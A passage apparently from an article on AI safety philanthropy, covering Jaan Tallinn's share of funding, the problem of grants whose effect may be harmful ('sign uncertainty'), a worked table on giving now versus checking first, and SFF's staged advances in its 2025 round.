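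Tallinn's share of all AI safety philanthropy is hard to estimate because the public figures are incomplete. The public database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, may lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. Tallinn's guess that the world spends under $1 billion a year on AI safety seems to include spending by companies. His $51 million for 2024 would be about 5% of $1 billion, and a larger share of the part that comes from donors. The 2025 round added between $25 million and $35 million, depending on the matches. Coefficient Giving recently promised $50 million over two years to a single organisation, Kairos, which helps people enter the field. Tallinn is one of the largest donors, but the reader who credited him with a possible majority was also judging the quality of what he funds, and others would judge it differently.

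### Grants that might do harm

Making a grant quickly is only good if the grant itself does good. Tallinn uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether an action's effect is positive or negative. This is worse than not knowing how large a benefit will be, because a bigger or faster grant may do more damage. For example, a course that trains safety researchers may end up supplying AI companies with staff, and a scenario like *AI 2027* could persuade governments to slow AI down or to race harder.

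Tallinn accepted that Ellen's objection to his AI investments raised this problem. He added that "sign uncertainty sucks" and that it comes up repeatedly in the debates during SFF's rounds. He also said he could not remember worrying that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good. He thinks venture capitalists dismiss the dangers of AI mainly because their experience with other companies makes it hard to take the idea of a harmful one seriously.

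The effect on timing can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a grant will do either one unit of good or one unit of harm. The donor can give now or spend five months finding out which, then pay only if the grant is good. The donor sees a fixed chance each year that money will come too late:

| Chance that the grant does harm | Value of giving now | Value of checking first, 25% yearly chance of being too late | Value of checking first, 50% yearly chance |
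|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

A donor who sees a 25% yearly chance should give at once if the risk of harm is below about 10%, and check first if it is higher. At a 50% yearly chance, the threshold rises to about 20%. Short timelines therefore justify taking more risk, but checking first still makes sense when the risk of harm is high enough.

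The answer depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If it were three times as large as the benefit, the first donor should give at once only up to a risk of about 4%, instead of 10%. If five months of discussion caught only half of the harmful grants, that limit would rise from 10% to about 17%. Recommenders who have nine minutes for each application probably catch fewer harmful grants than they would like.

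A donor in a hurry should send clearly good grants through the fastest channel and hold back the doubtful ones, but SFF does not always do this. In 2025 its Recommenders publicly disowned two of the 88 recommendations, and Speculators had already awarded money to both recipients before the round's decisions: $305,000 of the $667,000 for the fertility company Ovelle Bio, and $18,240 of the $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology.

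SFF does not publish the Recommenders' reasons for objecting, which may not have been about harm. Either way, their objections came too late to stop the advances.

Paying in stages is safer. A small advance lets an organisation start work, and the larger payment can wait until more people have looked for ways the project could backfire. Many Speculation Grants already fit this pattern, including the AI Futures Project's $95,000 grant, although Speculators may have kept them small mainly to protect their own budgets.
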